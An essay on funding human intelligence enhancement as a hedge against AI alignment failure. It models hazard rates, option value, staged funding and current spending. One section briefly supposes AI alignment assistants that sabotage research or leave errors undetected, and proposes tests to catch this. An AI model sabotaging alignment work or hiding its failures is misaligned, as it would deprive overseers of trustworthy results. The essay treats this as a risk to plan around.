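The gain is largest at a hazard rate of about 2%. Below that, a catastrophe is unlikely in any given five-year period. At much higher rates, the catastrophe nearly always comes before enhanced people can finish their work. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% cuts the gain by a factor of more than 300, so someone who is sure the hazard rate is 20% can ignore enhancement.

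*New cause area* argues that a solution in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk substantially, even for someone who expects AGI within 15 years. The reduction is 5 percentage points at a 5% annual hazard rate and about 1 point at 10%. But a grant that can speed up only the early stages is unlikely to save ten years.

### Why an average date is the wrong input

Most funders do not know the hazard rate. Suppose one thinks there is an 80% chance that it is 20% a year and a 20% chance that it is 2%. The right calculation works out the gain in each case and then averages:

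(80% × 0.006) + (20% × 3.9) ≈ 0.8 points

More than 99% of this comes from the slow case. The funder thinks the slow case is unlikely, but it is almost the only case where an earlier start makes a difference.

Averaging before calculating gives a wrong answer, and the size and direction of the error depend on which average the funder uses:

| Input | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average hazard rate | 16.4% | 0.03 points |
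| Median date of catastrophe | 4.2 years | 0.05 points |
| Mean date of catastrophe | 13.5 years | 1.2 points |
| **Both cases, worked out separately** | | **0.8 points** |

The median is far too pessimistic here because it barely reflects the slow case, but using the mean is too optimistic because it amounts to assuming a moderately slow future when the future is probably fast and possibly very slow.

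Economists have the same problem when they value a benefit that arrives centuries from now, because nobody knows future interest rates. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) shows that they should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today under each rate), not the rates themselves. High rates shrink a distant benefit to almost nothing, so the lowest possible rate ends up determining its value.

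The chance of avoiding catastrophe works like a discount factor. In the funder's 80/20 example, the hazard rate starts at 16.4%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the fast case looks less likely and the rate falls to about 8%. It is about 3% after 20 years and almost exactly 2% after 38.

Real forecasts can be just as spread out. The philosopher Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, 12 years away, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. A constant hazard rate with the same median would put the top of that range at about 40 years. A funder who used only Ord's median would therefore leave out most of the futures in which an earlier start helps.

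The probability of the slow case therefore matters much more to a funder than whether the fast case means three years or six. Raising that probability from 20% to 40% doubles the gain, and lowering it to 5% cuts the gain to 0.2 points.

### Testing the assumptions

The model has four simplifying assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that they need not be realistic.

**The hazard rate is constant.** This assumption is easy to relax. In the example the plan can't finish for at least 25 years, so the hazard rate before then matters only through the chance of surviving that long. If the rate is 20% a year for ten years and 2% afterwards, starting in 5 years instead of 10 is worth 0.5 points. If it is 1% a year for 20 years and 5% afterwards, the earlier start is worth 5.4 points.

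Both shapes have defenders. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes Carl Shulman's argument for the first. Developers have been increasing computing power about four times as fast as they did for most of AI's history, so they are trying possible routes to AGI unusually quickly. On this view, the yearly chance of AGI is very high now and should fall if that growth slows before anyone builds it.

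Benson-Tilsen replies that the argument works only if developers are scaling up everything AGI needs, and he thinks they are adding few people with deep new ideas about intelligence. His odds imply a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year at first and 1.3% later. He gives a 40–45% chance that AGI arrives during a period of about 45 years that covers most of the possible finishing dates. Finishing five years sooner is therefore worth roughly 4.5 percentage points, nearly twice the figure in his worked example.

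While a halt to AI development holds, the hazard rate is close to zero, so finishing sooner gains very little. If a secure halt runs from year 40 to year 55, finishing in year 45 instead of year 50 makes no difference to AI risk. An earlier finish is worth most when the halt is about to collapse.

**The calculation assumes that AI progress and enhancement are independent.** They probably aren't, since fast AI progress should also speed up biology. But that barely helps reprogenetics in the fast case. At a 20% annual hazard rate, the chance of getting through the 20-year wait is 1.2%, even if AI provides a working method tomorrow and later solves every research problem instantly.

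A recession or war might slow both fields, so futures with slow AI progress might also have slow progress in biology. If the starting dates were both ten years later, at a 2% hazard rate, the gain would fall from 3.9 points to 3.2. That loss is fairly small compared with the effect of the hazard rate.

**Catastrophe is certain without the plan.** This assumption is a much bigger exaggeration, and probably worst in the slow case, which supplies nearly all the gain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that an AI takeover is less likely if AI arrives later. Society would have more time to learn about the problem and spend money on it, and progress would probably be slower once AI began to automate its own development. The main counterargument is that later AI might not learn from human text, and so might be less safe than today's models.

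Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, similarly expects more people to work on these risks in the future, which is a reason to prioritize risks that might arrive early. If later researchers have an even chance of solving the problem without enhancement, the gain in the slow case halves. However, later funding can't shorten the time children take to grow up, so if enhancement turns out to be necessary, the expectation that many people will care about AI risk in 2045 is a poor reason to delay it.

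Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 55–90% more when AI research is fully automated by 2035 than by 2045, mainly because authoritarian countries may have more influence by the later date. A funder who agreed would value a given risk reduction about 35–47% less in the slow case than in the medium one. The estimate depends on very speculative guesses about politics, and I would give it much less weight than the lower risk of takeover.

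The model gives enhanced people a 93% chance of solving alignment within 50 years of the method becoming available, which Benson-Tilsen calls arguably optimistic, though not crazy. If there is only a 50% chance that they can solve it at all, the gain halves. Slower research also reduces the gain. At a 5% hazard rate, it falls from 2.4 points to 1.0 if each stage takes four years instead of two.

Benson-Tilsen also concedes that a funder may not be able to save 5 or 10 years. If a grant makes lab-made eggs available a year sooner, the first enhanced people will be born a year sooner only if nothing else delays them. If the law would have delayed those births anyway, the grant saves no time.

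### Scaling the result down

A funder can replace the last two assumptions with the earlier estimates:

gain = P(failure) × P(catastrophe falls between the two dates, given failure) × net effect

This calculation uses the dates when enhanced people would first do useful work. It leaves out the ten research stages because the estimated net effect already accounts for the possibility that enhanced people won't finish in time.

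A funder who multiplied Benson-Tilsen's 2.4 points by the 5% probability of the hedge world would double-count the risk that the catastrophe comes first, because both figures already allow for it.

The central estimates are a 50% chance that AI-assisted alignment fails, a 10% chance of then avoiding catastrophe for 38 years, and a net effect of 20 points. The calculation still needs the annual risk of catastrophe just before year 38. A constant annual risk of about 5.9% would give a 10% chance of lasting that long. But a world that has lasted 38 years probably has slow AI or a durable halt, so the annual risk by then could easily be 2%.

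| | Hazard rate of 2% near year 38 | Hazard rate of 5.9% near year 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people arrive one year sooner | 0.02 points | 0.06 points |
| Enhanced people arrive five years sooner | 0.11 points | 0.35 points |

For example, at 2% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe until year 33 is 10% ÷ 0.98^5, or 11.06%. The chance of a catastrophe in the next five years is therefore 1.06%, and 50% × 1.06% × 20% is about 0.11 percentage points.

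The same estimates value having enhancement at all at 1 point, and getting it five years earlier is worth between a tenth and a third of that. A funder who is only 75% confident that enhanced people would help should halve every figure in the table.

### Acceleration compared with a longer pause

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen wrote that having enhanced people a year sooner is "almost as valuable" as having AGI a year later, if alignment is too hard to solve in time without them. In 2026 he went further, arguing that if the world has a single long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth exactly as much as extending a pause in AI development by a year.

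Solving alignment a year sooner is worth as much as delaying the catastrophe by a year, because all that matters is which comes first. Suppose enhanced people would solve alignment in year 46, but the catastrophe would come halfway through year 45. Either change would prevent the catastrophe. In Benson-Tilsen's example with a 5% hazard rate, making the method available in four years instead of five is worth 0.55 points, and so is adding one year without risk before the plan finishes.

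This comparison is a useful answer to people who support a pause but see no point in enhancement. *New cause area* notes that a pause still needs some solution at the end of it. But an earlier start is worth the same as a pause only under fairly strict conditions.

The most important condition is that enhancement is the only solution. Unlike faster enhancement, a longer pause also gives ordinary researchers more time to solve alignment, with or without AI assistance, and gives governments more time to build institutions that can control AI. On the scaled-down estimates, gaining one year for enhancement reduces the risk by 0.02–0.06 points. If everything else people do with an extra year of pause reduces the risk by more than that, a year of pause is worth more than twice as much as a year of acceleration.

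The pause also has to delay the danger by a full year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that a hardware overhang could increase AI risk. An overhang is computing power that builds up while developers aren't using it and lets them catch up quickly afterwards. If a year's pause delays the danger by only six months, a year's acceleration is worth two years of pause. Enhancement research also has to continue at full speed during the pause.

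Dangers other than AI are a reason to speed up safety work rather than delay AI. During a pause, the world is still exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk only if AI risk is high relative to other risks. Bostrom adds that delay postpones the benefits of AI, including for people who will die without them. Finishing the safety work sooner has neither drawback and might allow a pause to end earlier.

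Even when an extra year of pause and a year's faster enhancement are worth the same, both can be worth almost nothing. Kokotajlo's proposed US-China deal, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would delay superintelligence until around 2040. The central estimate has enhanced people starting useful work in 2064. If the catastrophe came soon after 2040, either change would still leave them more than 20 years late. Kokotajlo's plan can succeed without them because it relies on existing researchers using the extra years, with frontier developers publishing their training methods and alignment techniques to speed up the work.

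## Deciding whether to start now or wait for evidence about AI assistance

A funder who waits a few years might learn that AI can do the alignment research, and could then spend the enhancement money on something else. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. They usually find that uncertainty is a reason to wait, but for projects that take a long time to finish, it is a weaker reason and can instead be a reason to start sooner.

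### The case for waiting

The standard argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open. If people will know more later about what the land is worth, preserving it today has an extra benefit, a form of option value, because they can still act on what they learn.

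Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build, and next year the company will learn whether the factory is worth $180 million or $40 million, which are equally likely. Building today has an expected profit of $10 million. If the company waits and builds only after good news, its expected profit is 50% × $80 million, or $40 million. Ignoring interest and a year's lost sales, waiting adds $30 million to the expected profit, because it avoids a $60 million loss half the time.

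If the factory might instead be worth $220 million or nothing, the average is the same, but the expected profit from waiting rises to $60 million. In this simple case, more uncertainty always strengthens the argument for waiting.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two theories have the same mathematical form:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

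A is the future benefit of going ahead, B is the future benefit of holding off, and E means the expected value. In the first term, the decision-maker learns both benefits and then picks the larger. In the second, they choose before learning the benefits, based on the expected values. The first term is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal if waiting brings no useful information.

This formula measures only the value of learning, but a funder needs to know the net value of postponing. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two. A funder can't recover $50 million spent on enhancement or five years spent waiting.

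The case for doing some of a project now is also stronger if only starting it can produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site is worth developing.

A funder of enhancement needs evidence about both AI-assisted alignment and whether lab-made eggs produce healthy animals. The evidence about AI will arrive whether or not anyone funds enhancement, but someone has to pay for the animal experiments. The prospect of better evidence about AI is therefore a reason to postpone large payments, but a much weaker reason to postpone cheap tests of the biology.

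### What long construction times change

Many large projects take years to complete, and companies pay for them in stages. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1987) studied projects that can only be built so fast and earn nothing until they are complete. It found that uncertainty discourages investment even more when companies can adjust their spending along the way. With moderate uncertainty, a company that only compared expected costs and benefits could invest far too much.

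Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found in 1996 that long delays can have the opposite effect. Stein and Stone (2013) explain why in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D*. A company that postpones a project with no delay gives up profits it can already see, while postponing one with a long delay gives up profits some years away, which could be very large if the market does well. If the market does badly, the company can abandon the project and lose only what it has spent so far. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, note that in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, this right to abandon the project strengthens the incentive to invest.

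For example, a power plant might take five years and $20 million to plan, then another five years to build. When planning ends, the company will learn whether demand is high or low, which are equally likely, and it can abandon the plant if demand is low. If it waits for this news before it starts planning, the plant opens five years later and misses five years of profit. Starting now has a 50% chance of wasting the $20 million, for an expected waste of $10 million.

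| | Yearly profit if demand is high | Yearly profit if demand is low | Expected gain from opening five years sooner | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less uncertainty | $3m | −$1m | 50% × 5 × $3m = $7.5m | Wait |
| More uncertainty | $7m | −$5m | 50% × 5 × $7m = $17.5m | Start now |

Profits are after construction costs and average $1 million a year in both rows. More uncertainty makes high demand more profitable and low demand more costly, but the company never suffers the larger loss because it would abandon the plant.

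Maoz found limits to this effect in *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* (2008), using a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model that can be solved exactly. If the delay is short, more uncertainty always discourages investment. If the delay is long enough, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and discourages it beyond that. Longer delays widen the range in which more uncertainty encourages investment.

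The effect may also be small. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) modeled an electricity company with realistic costs. Uncertainty made the company postpone a plant that took one year to build, but made it start a plant that took eight years only slightly earlier. So a long lead time removes much of the usual reason to wait, but doesn't necessarily create a strong reason to hurry.

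Uncertainty about how long enhancement will take is a clearer argument for starting now. Jeon and Nishihara show that a company should invest sooner when it doesn't know how long construction will take, because it gains more from finishing early than it loses from finishing late. The same is true of enhancement. At a 5% annual hazard rate, the chance of avoiding catastrophe during a 30-year lead time is 21%. If the lead time is equally likely to be 20 or 40 years, the average chance is 24%.

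Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, finds an exception for investors who don't know the odds and plan for the worst plausible ones. They should wait longer than usual if the odds are unclear enough and the operational delay is long enough. Both conditions apply to enhancement. But an ordinary investor's worst case is that the project earns nothing, whereas a safety funder's worst case is that AI assistance fails, which is when enhancement is most useful. It is therefore unclear whether a cautious safety funder should start now or wait.

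### From moving prices to a one-off discovery

Most of these models concern a price or a level of demand that keeps changing, but whether AI can do alignment research is closer to a single unknown fact. In *Wait-and-see*, Stokey (2016) studies a similar case, in which companies know that a tax will change but not what the new rate will be. Their best plan includes a period of waiting, during which they save up projects and cash to invest heavily once they know the rate.

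That plan works because the projects are still available afterwards. A funder that waits five years can keep a list of promising laboratories, but it loses five years in which experiments could have run and children could have been growing up. If AI assistance then fails, heavy spending would make up for only part of the delay.

Elections provide some evidence about one-off events. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* finds that US companies cut investment by 5% before elections for state governor, and by up to 15% if they are especially exposed to politics. *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty* (Atanassov, Julio and Leng, 2024) finds that research and development instead increases around close elections.

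In *Research finds political uncertainty leads to growth, innovation* (Irwin-Gish, 2025), Atanassov explains the effect with the example of a company considering $9 million of research on solar panels. In a stable political environment the research is worth $7.26 million, so the company shouldn't do it. Before an election that might bring in subsidies, the research is worth $11.23 million, because it gives the company a chance to expand if a candidate who supports subsidies wins. Stein and Stone also find that uncertainty increased research spending among 3,965 US companies, though it reduced their spending on buildings and equipment.

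The early stages of enhancement are research, so this evidence favors starting them. But it is only partly relevant, because companies also do research to avoid falling behind competitors, and they learn the result of an election within months.

In deciding whether to start now, a funder should focus on how likely AI assistance is to fail, and not treat uncertainty as a reason to start in its own right. More uncertainty can mean larger possible profits for a company, but it doesn't make preventing a catastrophe more valuable. The case for enhancement gets stronger if the chance of failure rises from 20% to 50%, which makes the outcome more uncertain, and stronger still if it then rises to 80%, which makes the outcome less uncertain.

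### Working through the decision

Suppose enhancement has two stages. Stage one is early research and costs $50 million. Stage two costs $500 million, and the funder pays for it only if AI assistance fails. AI assistance has a 20% chance of failing, and the funder will know in five years whether it has. Enhanced people are ready in year 30 if the funder starts now, or in year 35 if the funder waits to find out.

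If AI assistance fails, the hazard rate for catastrophe is 5% a year, counted from today. Enhanced people who arrive in time have a 30% chance of averting it. All these numbers are illustrative.

| | Start now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of stage one | $50m | 20% × $50m = $10m |
| Expected cost of stage two | 20% × $500m = $100m | 20% × $500m = $100m |
| **Total expected cost** | **$150m** | **$110m** |
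| Chance of no catastrophe before enhanced people are ready, given failure | 0.95^30 = 21.5% | 0.95^35 = 16.6% |
| **Reduction in risk** | 20% × 30% × 21.5% = **1.29 points** | 20% × 30% × 16.6% = **1.00 points** |

Starting now costs $40 million more on average than waiting and reduces the risk by about 0.29 percentage points more, which is $137 million per percentage point. The funder can compare this with the cost of other safety work.

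The extra cost is low because the funder risks only the $50 million. Stage two costs ten times as much, but under either plan the funder pays for it only after AI assistance has failed. The extra cost depends heavily on the other assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row except the last changes only the assumptions listed in it. The last row uses the central estimates from earlier sections.

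| Change | Extra expected cost | Extra reduction in risk | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | 0.29 points | $137m |
| The hazard begins in year 5 instead of today | $40m | 0.38 points | $106m |
| AI assistance has a 50% chance of failing | $25m | 0.73 points | $34m |
| Enhanced people reduce risk by a net 20 points, after subtracting the harm they might do | $40m | 0.19 points | $206m |
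| Later AI tools cut the delay from waiting to one year | $40m | 0.06 points | about $620m |
| Starting now saves only one year | $40m | 0.05 points | about $760m |
| Central estimates: 50% chance of failure, 10% chance of then avoiding catastrophe for 38 years, hazard of 2% a year after that, net effect of 20 points | $25m | 0.10 points | $260m |

The chance that AI assistance fails matters so much because it affects both the cost and the benefit of starting now. When failure is likely, the funder will probably need stage one anyway, so paying for it early wastes less money.

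The strongest argument for waiting is that AI tools may soon do stage one much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, uses drug discovery as an example. If AI is about to greatly speed up the search for new drugs, searching by hand today has little lasting value, because later discoveries will soon far outnumber the early ones. The paper makes an exception for work with unavoidable delays, such as negotiating treaties and training people.

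AI could shorten the research needed for human intelligence enhancement, but it can't make children grow up faster. Starting now also speeds up only the research. AI might speed up this research even if it fails at alignment, because biologists can check a result in the laboratory and alignment researchers often can't. If there is an even chance that AI tools will cut the delay to one year, the average price is about $225 million a point.

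The assumption that $50 million saves five years is also generous. If it saved only about one year, which is Denecke and Korpan's guess for lab-made eggs, the price would be about $760 million a point. Cheap experiments to determine which method to pursue might save much more time per dollar.

### Paying for vaccines before the trials ended

The best-known recent example of paying early is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to develop COVID-19 vaccines. *Preparing for a Pandemic* notes that companies normally wait to see whether a vaccine works before scaling up manufacturing. In 2020, they began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

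The US government paid for COVID-19 vaccines in stages. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reports that awards from March to June 2020 mostly funded development and trials, while awards from July to December mostly paid for manufacturing or doses. The government later used options in those contracts to buy more doses.

Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, estimate that building vaccine factories during the trials instead of afterwards saved about $3 trillion. They assume that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month worldwide and that factories took three months to prepare. A more detailed model gave the same estimate.

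The United States spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates. If the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, or about $33 billion a day, ending it just one day sooner would have justified the spending. Athey and colleagues cite a model in which the best plan was to back 27 candidates and spend more than three times as much. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) concludes that buyers who want vaccines sooner should pay for manufacturing capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

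Some of the vaccines took longer to succeed. GAO reported that regulators had authorized two of the six for emergency use by the end of January 2021. RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals, reported that the Sanofi and GSK vaccine was still in early trials and that large-scale manufacturing of it had not begun.

Deciding whether to wait was much easier for vaccines than it is for enhancement. The pandemic was already killing people, so every month of delay meant more deaths, and trials gave a fairly clear answer within months. In the enhancement example, a five-year delay changes the outcome in only about 3 futures out of 1,000. The vaccine program is good evidence that wasting some money can be sensible when delay is very harmful, but a funder still has to show that delaying enhancement is harmful.

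### Whether anyone would notice the failure in time

The decision tree assumes that the funder will know in five years whether AI assistance has failed, but the funder may never get a clear answer. Bowkis and colleagues describe three kinds of failure: getting stuck, sabotage and undetected errors. Only the first is sure to be noticed. The other two could stay hidden until it is too late for the hedge to help.

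The 20% in the tree should therefore include only failures that people notice before a catastrophe. If half of all failures stay hidden, that figure falls to 10%. Starting now then costs an extra $45 million for 0.15 points, or about $310 million a point.

Even a visible failure of alignment could be hard to recognize. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a "boiling the frog" problem, in which each advance is too small to convince everyone that something serious is happening. Similarly, each new model might have a few worrying faults that developers fix well enough to carry on, without ever reaching a point where they admit that the plan isn't working.

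AI companies also know more than outsiders, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed, and they have commercial reasons to be optimistic. An outside funder could easily learn of a failure a year or two after the companies' own staff.

The funder may therefore reach year five without a clear answer and have to decide whether to pay for stage two anyway. Suppose a clear answer would come after another five years, and p is the funder's current probability that AI assistance has failed or will fail. If there has been no catastrophe so far, the calculation is:

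- Paying now wastes an expected (1 − p) × $500 million.
- It reduces the risk by p × 30% × (0.95^25 − 0.95^30), or p × 1.88 points.

| Probability of failure in year five | Price per point of starting stage two at once |
|---|---|
| 20% | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $270 million |
| 66% | $137 million |
| 80% | $66 million |

A funder who was willing to pay $137 million a point for stage one should therefore start stage two when failure looks about two-thirds likely. It would be a mistake to wait for certainty, or to pay for stage two while the likelihood of failure is still the original 20%, when it costs about eight times as much per point.

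### When to expand, continue or stop

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of very rapid AI progress, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. A funder could use the same trigger to review the enhancement program instead of waiting for year five. Writing down the conditions for each decision beforehand would make it harder to keep funding a favorite project or to ignore bad news about AI.

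No standard set of conditions exists for enhancement. The ones below are suggestions, based on what the hedge needs in order to work.

| Decision | Evidence about AI | Evidence about biology |
|---|---|---|
| Expand to stage two | Failure looks at least two-thirds likely, and a halt or a long slowdown gives enhanced people a realistic chance of arriving in time | Animals born after several rounds of selection or many edits are healthy and fertile, and at least one method works in human cells |
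| Continue stage one | AI does well on alignment tasks with clear scores, but nobody can tell whether its conceptual work is sound | Researchers pass intermediate steps, such as growing human eggs from stem cells to maturity |
| Stop | AI's conceptual work passes independent tests over several generations of models, or a long enough delay has become very unlikely | Several methods fail for reasons that more money won't fix, or animals repeatedly have serious defects |

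A funder should expand only if both columns support it. Visible failure doesn't justify expanding if companies are about to build superintelligence anyway, nor does a long halt if the biology doesn't work. A funder should stop if either column supports stopping.

The AI column needs tests that don't depend on whether research looks convincing. One test is to plant mistakes in alignment papers and see whether AI reviewers find them. Another is to have AI researchers predict how the next model will behave in untested situations, then check the predictions after its release. A run of correct predictions should lower the estimated chance of failure.

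The funder should also divide stage two into smaller payments, to keep the option of abandoning the program for as long as possible. For example, the first $100 million could pay for studies in monkeys, and the funder could release the rest only if the animals stay healthy.

Enhancement is harder to abandon than a factory. A funder can stop paying, but fertility companies may keep using a published method. Any children born may need medical follow-up for decades, whatever happens with AI. The safest time to stop is therefore before the first pregnancy, and a funder who continues past that point should set aside money for the children's care.

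AE Studio, a software consultancy, set out in 2016 to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, partly to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. It later decided that AI was arriving too soon for this plan and moved its main effort to alignment research. By then it had about 150 staff, including neuroscientists and machine learning engineers, and it hoped to reuse much of their experience.

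The tree somewhat supports that decision. If the hazard rate is 10% instead of 5%, starting now costs about $380 million per point, up from $137 million. AE Studio could also switch with little loss because its staff had skills useful for alignment. A laboratory that grows eggs from stem cells could not switch in this way, so its funder would lose more by stopping.

The program should end on news of fast AI progress only if that news also makes a long delay much less likely, because the value of starting earlier depends mostly on the chance of a long delay.

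AE Studio partly gave up on brain interfaces, but one of its proposals still was to use advanced AI to speed up research on them, then use the interfaces to help human alignment researchers. This plan assumes that waiting for better AI is worthwhile, which is more plausible for methods that enhance adults, because their benefits don't depend on children growing up first.

### Investing the money and spending it later

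A funder who waits can also invest the money. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $50 million becomes about $64 million in five years. Waiting also postpones stage two from year 5 to year 10. Including investment returns raises the extra cost of starting now from $40 million to $59 million in today's money, or from $137 million to about $203 million a point. This makes waiting noticeably more attractive, but it matters less than whether AI tools can shorten the delay.

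*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model of this choice for AI safety as a whole. Once a decade, donors decide how much to spend on research and how much to invest, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

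The best spending rate depends on the median date for AGI:

- For a median of 2050, donors should spend up to about 3% of their money a year, with the peak in the decades around that date.
- For a median 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year.
- For a median ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived.

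These rates are surprisingly low, partly because money left over after AGI arrives still has value in the model. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was to spend much faster, in some cases everything at once. That version better fits a funder whose only aim is to reduce AI risk. Even the model's shortest median timeline, ten years, is longer than most of the forecasts from late 2026.

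The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. This assumption is poor for most safety work and much worse for enhancement. Donors in the model can invest for 30 years and then buy all the research they need just before AGI arrives. A funder who waited that long to pay for reprogenetics would have no enhanced adults when AGI arrived, however much money they had.

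In a reply to a reader, the author adapts the model to people's time. If recruiting and training grow the workforce by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050, nearly everyone should build up the field until 2050 and then turn to direct research. The exact result isn't realistic, but it suggests using some of the first $50 million to train biologists and build laboratories now, which would allow a later funder to spend $500 million much faster.

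A funder should keep money meant for enhancement in investments that would hold their value during an AI slowdown. Shares in AI companies would probably rise most if AI progressed quickly, when enhancement is least likely to help. If progress stalled or governments imposed a halt, those shares could fall sharply just when the funder needed money for stage two.

A sensible compromise is to pay for the slow early work now and invest the money set aside for stage two. At a 5% return, a funder would need about $392 million today to have $500 million in five years, and could spend that money on other safety work if AI assistance succeeded. A smaller funder could ask other donors to pledge money for stage two, to be paid if the agreed conditions are met. If nobody is likely to pay for stage two, the case for funding stage one is much weaker.

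## Counting current spending and what more money could buy

An additional dollar for enhancement is worth more if few others fund it. Estimates of current spending can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on what counts as enhancement.

### A counting rule

It helps to sort the money into three groups:

1. Money that people give to enhancement because they worry about AI, such as donations to Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project.
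2. Money for strong enhancement from people with other motives, such as investors who hope to sell it to parents.
3. Money for fertility treatment, disease prevention or medical implants that may also help enhancement in passing.

A funder should count money as spending on human intelligence enhancement only if that is its stated purpose. If the count included any technology that might eventually enhance intelligence, it would take in most of the world's research on stem cells and gene editing.

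The first group is the right one for comparing enhancement with other AI safety work, since the same donors fund both. The other two help show how much a new grant would add, because a biologist can use a better way of growing human eggs whether an AI safety donor or a fertility company paid for it.

A funder should also count grants separately from budgets and pledges. A foundation may give out less than it budgeted, and a pledge of shares can take decades to turn into grants. Money that one foundation passes to another should be counted only once.

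### Money given because of AI risk

The largest item is a 2026 grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, including $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". That is 10% of the planned total, the same share as each of its rounds for climate change and animal welfare.

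In its announcement, SFF gives AI as a reason for the round, warning that AI could replace the human species and arguing that enhancing intelligence would help people keep pace. Charities and companies could apply for funding for technical research or for philosophical work on how people should use the technology. The announcement does not require strong enhancement, so some of the money may go to projects with small benefits. Benson-Tilsen, one of several people evaluating applications, is mainly interested in methods that could produce geniuses, but he does not make the final decision.

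The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to announce its recommendations for the enhancement round by the end of November 2026, and does not appear to have done so yet. The total could well exceed the plan. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, a 2024 round on hardware safeguards for AI distributed $4.1 million against an estimate of $1–4 million. The main 2025 round recommended $34.3 million against an estimate of $10–20 million, and a similar overrun would take the enhancement round to about $7 million. But the evaluators for the fairness part of the 2025 round recommended $1.8 million, below the planned minimum of $2 million.

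One grant is hard to classify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company working on lab-made eggs. Nate Soares was one of six evaluators in the track that recommended most of that money, but the announcement lists the purpose only as "general support". The grant belongs in the first group if the aim was to make people smarter, and in the third if it was fertility treatment.

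The Berkeley Genomics Project is much smaller. Benson-Tilsen's account on Manifund, a website for funding projects, shows 24 donations totaling $106,502 between about March 2025 and January 2026. One donation was $75,000, and the other 23 averaged about $1,400. Donors can also give through another organization, so the total may be higher.

The project's Manifund page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, describes reducing existential risk as the ultimate goal and lists a salary, research contractors and events as planned expenses. One donor gave $7,000 after guessing that smart enough people would halve existential risk if they came of age in time.

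### Private money with other motives

Investors have put far more into embryo editing. Ifeng's *What kind of business are "designer babies"?* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised nearly $30 million in 2025. Its backers include the chief executives of OpenAI and Coinbase, Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. Preventive says it will first find out whether embryo editing can treat disease safely, so its money belongs in the third group.

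Nucleus Genomics also belongs there. It charges $9,999 to screen embryos for diseases and traits, including IQ, and offers the service through more than 165 clinics. It is paying for research on heritable editing at Columbia University and hopes to sell editing later. Origin Genomics, founded in March 2026, wants to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

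Bootstrap Bio came closest to the second group. Its founder, Chase Denecke, coauthored the proposals for raising intelligence by editing embryos and adult brains. The company closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money, and it has not disclosed how much it raised. Denecke told the Financial Times that few venture capitalists understand the technology or how it could make money. One investor, LongGame Ventures, said it was reluctant to invest in embryo editing soon because of ethical problems.

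Some projects fail for reasons other than a lack of money. Manhattan Genomics dissolved after its founders disagreed about where to operate, and its co-founder Cathy Tie says it returned all its capital to investors.

### What AI safety donors give

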